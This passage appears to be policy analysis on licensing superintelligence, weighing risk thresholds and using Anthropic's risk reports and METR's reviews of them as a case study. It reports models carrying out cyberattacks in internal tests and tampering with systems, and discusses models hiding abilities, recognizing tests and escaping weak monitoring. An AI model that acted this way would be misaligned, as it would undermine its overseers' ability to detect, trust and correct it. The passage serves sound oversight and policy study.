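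No workable rule can require proof that the risk is zero, because no argument or test could supply it. Regulators who license dangerous technologies instead set a numerical limit on the risk. American aviation guidance, for example, aims to limit catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to about one per billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a figure with tests of parts and records of millions of flights. Nobody could support a comparable figure for a superintelligence, so a rule that demanded one might amount to a permanent ban. Supporters of the 2025 statement may accept that, but they can expect opponents to point it out.

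Approval also has drawbacks that do not depend on how dangerous the systems are. It delays useful products and favors companies that can afford the paperwork. Lazar and colleagues warned in 2023 that rules proposed by the industry's leaders would further entrench their power. These are good reasons to require approval only for the few most capable systems, but they would be weak reasons to require none if the chance of killing everyone were anywhere near 1%.

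### METR's review of Anthropic

A recent review shows how much the choice of rule matters. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for models that tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests.

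Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. It claims, for example, that the models are probably not hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if such misalignment had been missed. The report also lists ways the case could fail. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as they get larger.

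Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed this part of the report in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

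Based on METR's review, Anthropic would be allowed to proceed under a rule that lets developers continue unless someone shows harm, or one that requires only that the models be more likely safe than not, but not under a rule that requires the company to rule out dangerous misalignment with confidence. The review is consistent, because the researchers' best guess can be favorable even when the evidence for it is thin.

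Their main reason for reassurance is also temporary. Limited ability makes a model safe whatever its goals are, but a superintelligence by definition would not have that limit. Its safety would have to come from its training and the safeguards around it, which METR found the least convincing parts of Anthropic's case.

The review has weaknesses as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set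 as an early warning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic this time withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. A regulator with the power to refuse approval could insist on seeing such evidence, but the public might still have to rely on the regulator's account of it.

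The timing of approval matters too. Anthropic described two new models in August, and its staff were already using the more capable one heavily before its release. In its report, Anthropic judged that misalignment was more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use inside the company than through customers' use. If that is right, a law that requires approval only before release would apply after the more dangerous stage had begun.
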